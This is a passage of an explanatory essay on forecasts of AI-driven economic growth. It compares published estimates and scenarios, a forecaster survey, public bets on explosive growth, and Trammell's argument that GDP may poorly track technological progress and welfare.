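Many of the highest figures come from people who build AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year, according to Moll and Imas. In August 2025, the interviewer in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* had attributed a figure of 10 percent to him. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead could bring growth of 30 percent a year or more.

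Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and told people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but the phrase could also mean doublings that take several years each. Two doublings in a decade would require growth of only about 15 percent a year.

As quoted, the speakers say what could happen but give no probabilities. Their claims are hard to test, and it is hard to know how much of the economy each speaker expects machines to run.

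### How much automation each forecast assumes

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects 14 published estimates and their assumptions. The estimates range from Acemoglu's, which is very low, to that of GATE, Epoch AI's simulation of the world economy. Estimates by the bank Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, and the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh fall in between.

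| Forecast | Period | Effect on growth per year | Assumption about automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Ten years | Adds 0.07 points | AI affects 4.6% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | To 2035 | Adds 0.15 points | AI affects about 10% of GDP |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Ten years after wide adoption | Adds 1.5 points | AI replaces up to a quarter of current work, none of it outdoor or physical |
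| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 20 years | Growth reaches 18% | Machines do all work within 20 years |
| GATE, 2025 | To 2035 | Growth reaches 30% | Machines do most tasks within two decades and eventually all of them |

Twelve of the 14 estimates put the extra growth below 3 percentage points a year. Only the other two assume full automation.

The agreement among the low estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them share inputs. Economists at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund adapted Acemoglu's method, and Penn Wharton used the same estimate he did, that companies will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of the tasks AI could do. The Bank for International Settlements assumed 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth, based partly on the Goldman Sachs estimate. The highest estimate needs as much caution, since Ege Erdil, GATE's lead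 author, has said that he does not expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

Forecasts can stay well below 10 percent a year even when they allow for full automation. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) simulated the years 2025 to 2045 a thousand times under two sets of rules. In "Tool World", AI can only assist people, and growth averages 2.0 percent a year. In "Agent World", AI can replace workers and researchers completely, yet growth in the median simulation is only 4.6 percent a year. The mean is 5.8 percent, because growth explodes in a few simulations.

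Growth in Agent World is often modest because computing power limits the number of AI workers. Sytsma did not know how many workers a given amount of hardware could run, so he let the number vary a thousandfold. He labels several other inputs "pure speculation". The report's main result, that Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045, also depends on the few simulations with explosive growth. Compounding the two worlds' median growth rates for twenty years gives a ratio of only about 1.7.

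### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out what three rates of AI progress would mean for the United States by 2030. It attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. The task shares below come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario | Share of the economy's tasks that AI does by 2030 | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
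|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher |

Growth passes 10 percent a year only in the extreme scenario. A gain of 32 percent over four years would add about 7 points a year on average, but almost all of the gain comes after 2027, and growth reaches 15 percent by 2030.

The model reaches growth of 15 percent without full automation. In it, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and robots do not improve rapidly. Faster research adds less than 1 percent to productivity by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues regard as probably too low. Nearly all of the boom therefore comes from automating cognitive work very quickly. Such gains can end once AI has taken over the work, and the model stops in 2030, so it cannot show whether the growth would last.

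Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some outside reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anthropic also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do. The typical answers implied an outcome close to the substantial scenario, and about a tenth of respondents had views consistent with the extreme one.

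### What forecasters expect if AI progress is rapid

In their survey, Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast American growth twice, once with no conditions and once assuming rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 while matching their cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario describes what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how widely businesses would use it.

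| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, rapid AI | Typical 10th to 90th percentile, 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of accurate predictions, gave it 12.6 percent. Both groups answered between October 2025 and February 2026, so these probabilities are somewhat dated. The growth forecasts for the rapid scenario should be less dated, because they assume the rapid AI progress happens.

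The median economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent a year even when machines have been better than people at most tasks for 15 years. Moll and Imas doubt that double-digit growth is near, but even they consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline. In a summary of the survey, Karger and colleagues report that economists cited the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories, and the time businesses need to adopt new tools. Some also thought that war, social collapse or people leaving the workforce could reduce output.

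Delays of that kind explain slow growth in 2030 much better than in the late 2040s. To forecast 3.5 percent growth for the later period, economists must also expect weak links to limit growth strongly or restrictions on AI to last. Individual forecasts vary widely around the medians, and some AI experts forecast growth well above 10 percent. The sample is also small, with 69 economists and 52 AI experts from 4,866 people invited.

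Forecasts for the whole century give higher odds of a boom. Davidson asked in 2021 whether world output would grow by more than 30 percent a year at any time before 2100. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance at about 50 percent if AI arrives that can broadly replace human labour.

### Bets on explosive growth

A few people have bet on the question. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, agreed in August 2026, the fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on the same side, and Andrew Ho staked $100,000 against each of them. The stakes total $60,000 on fast growth and $240,000 against it.

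The odds are 4 to 1 in each pair. If p is the probability of fast growth, a person who stakes $1 to win $4 breaks even when

4 × p = 1 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 20 percent. The fast-growth side should expect to gain if the true probability is higher than that, and the other side if it is lower.

This assumes that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins. The stakes are adjusted only for consumer price inflation, and in a booming economy people would be richer and could have earned far more by investing. If a dollar were worth half as much to the bettors in a boom, the break-even probability would rise to one third. But MacAskill's winnings would go to charity, and a charity working on AI risks might value the money more highly during a boom. Either way, the 20 percent figure comes from odds that five people accepted, so it is a poor estimate of what informed people believe on average.

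The threshold is high. The bettors count only humans in the population and measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not qualify. Growth of 12 percent a year would refute Moll's view that double-digit growth is extremely unlikely, but he would still win the bet. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario might fall just short, because with the population growing by about half a percent, total growth of 15 percent is a little over 14 percent per person. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, sides with Moll but treats the disagreement as serious.

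Matthew Barnett, who later helped to develop GATE, made two bets in 2023. Under the terms in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, he wins if gross world product exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30 percent in any year before 2043. Barnett staked $1,000 against $4,000 from Ted Sanders, and $500 against $2,000 from the economist Bryan Caplan. The odds are again 4 to 1, so the simple break-even probability is again 20 percent, but the threshold is higher and the period is about ten years longer. The bettors set the stakes in units of an American share index because a fixed sum might be trivial after a boom.

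Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones, to prevent such growth. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when a building permit can take a decade. The bet requires a rise of only 30 percent, so he overstates his opponent's claim. His point about permits still applies to a 30 percent rise, unless a few permissive countries grow fast enough to raise the world total by that much.

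### How technology could race ahead of GDP

All but one of these bets depend entirely on official GDP. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technological progress could speed up enormously while real GDP growth barely changed.

As in the weak-links argument, a good that becomes nearly free soon counts for almost nothing in GDP growth, because people spend so little on it. But Trammell is mainly interested in new goods. Imagine an economy that makes only food. The supply grows by 5 percent a year, and so does GDP. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People already have plenty of food, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. GDP growth falls towards 1 percent, even though everyone has as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well.

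Now suppose machines make the food supply grow by 50 percent a year instead of 5. The table uses a simple case of Trammell's formula, in which c units of a good give satisfaction of 1 − 1/(1 + c), so no amount of one good can give more than 1. People start with 10 units of food and 1 of music.

| Year | Food, growing 5% a year (start = 1) | GDP growth | Food, growing 50% a year (start = 1) | GDP growth |
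|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0% | 1 | 13.2% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.8% | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.7% | 58 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.5% | 3,300 | 1.0% |

Over the twenty years, GDP grows by an average of 1.7 percent a year with the slower technology and 2.6 percent with the faster one. The second economy ends up with more than a thousand times as much food as the first. But by year 10 its measured growth is lower than the first economy's, because almost none of people's spending goes to food. If nobody had invented music, the second economy's measured growth would have been 50 percent a year throughout.

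In this example GDP is a very poor guide to technology but a fairer guide to people's lives, since a thousandfold increase in food is worth little to someone who is already full. But GDP is a misleading guide to welfare when new goods arrive. Inventing music made people better off but lowered measured growth. If the music later disappeared, GDP would fall, and people would have the same food as in a world that never had music, but a lower GDP.

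Trammell extends the idea to an endless series of new goods. Anyone can now read *The Canterbury Tales* online for free, so its supply is in effect infinite, and readers spend their money on newer books, which are still scarce. In his model, every good eventually becomes free, but by then people have switched to newer ones, and GDP grows at a constant rate forever. He tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain the steady growth of frontier economies since the demographic transition.

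The argument requires new goods to keep arriving and to grow slowly while people spend heavily on them. Computer chips did the opposite. But Trammell plausibly suggests that variety might slow growth because a fixed number of researchers has to divide its effort among more products. If research on a single product would improve it by 5 percent a year, the same research spread evenly over ten products would improve each by only half a percent.

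Better statistics would solve only part of the problem. Official figures miss much of a new product's value, especially if it is free. Economists working on a measure called GDP-B try to fill this gap by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a product. Trammell's deeper objection would remain even with perfect data. Real GDP tracks well-being reliably only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending the same way at every income level. But a billionaire spends a far smaller share on food than a poor person does.

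Fixing the weights at the starting prices would be worse. In the example with fast-growing food, measured output would rise more than 800-fold in twenty years, almost entirely because the economy produced more food than people could eat.

Trammell still thinks measured growth could rise far above today's rate. He thinks machines will probably come to do everything, and if they do, he considers growth millions of times faster than today's a natural central case, by analogy with how fast octopuses can reproduce. But he also gives a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, permanently limits GDP first. Overall, he puts about a 50 percent chance on growth peaking at no more than ten times its present rate. That would be 20 to 30 percent a year, so his median forecast for peak growth is well above 10 percent, although he sets no date for it.

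### Fast growth with little benefit

GDP can also mislead in the other direction. If scarce beaches were holding back measured growth, a government could raise it by banning beach rentals. Spending would shift to goods that machines make in abundance, so GDP would grow faster even though people would be worse off.

A less artificial case is a boom whose gains go to few people. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is about a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers' share of it falls from 60 to 45 percent, so workers as a group earn about $20 trillion either way. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, growth reaches 18 percent a year while wages fall by about 85 percent. Taxes and transfers could spread the gains, but the growth rate would not show whether governments had done so.

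GDP also counts machines built to make more machines. An economy that reinvested nearly all its output could record very fast growth for years before households received much of the extra output.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that extra income does little for well-being once people have met their needs. They also argue that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because any gains in efficiency would be small compared with the increase in output. The first claim is contested, since surveys often find that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives. The second is easier to support, at least for a boom based on heavy industry, because world use of energy and most materials is still rising.

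### Other measures that could settle the dispute

Barnett and Sanders partly protected their bet against these problems by agreeing that Barnett also wins if the world's primary energy use, which covers all energy sources, exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent in a single year. Energy is a physical quantity, so changes in tastes and prices do not affect how statisticians add it up. Energy use usually grows by about 2 percent a year, so a 30 percent jump would be unmistakable.

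Rapid growth in energy use would be good evidence that machines and factories were multiplying, as Binder and Shulman expect. If energy use rose by 30 percent a year while GDP grew by 4 percent, Trammell's explanation would become much more likely. But slow growth in energy use would not show that technology had stalled, since more efficient chips can do more work with the same electricity. Rising energy use would also not prove that people were benefiting, since data centres could use a lot of power for work that nobody values much.

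To measure how well off people are, Trammell prefers an index he developed with Charles Jones, which combines interest rates with what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Indexes that simply add health or leisure to GDP would still have GDP's problems. He objects less to GDP as a rough guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, because people may give the most attention to the things they spend the most on.

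Future bettors could therefore choose a measure that fits their disagreement. Energy use and the output of machine tools suit a bet on whether factories can copy themselves quickly. For a bet on whether ordinary people will become much richer, median household consumption and life expectancy would be more useful than GDP per person, which can rise by 15 percent even if most households gain nothing.
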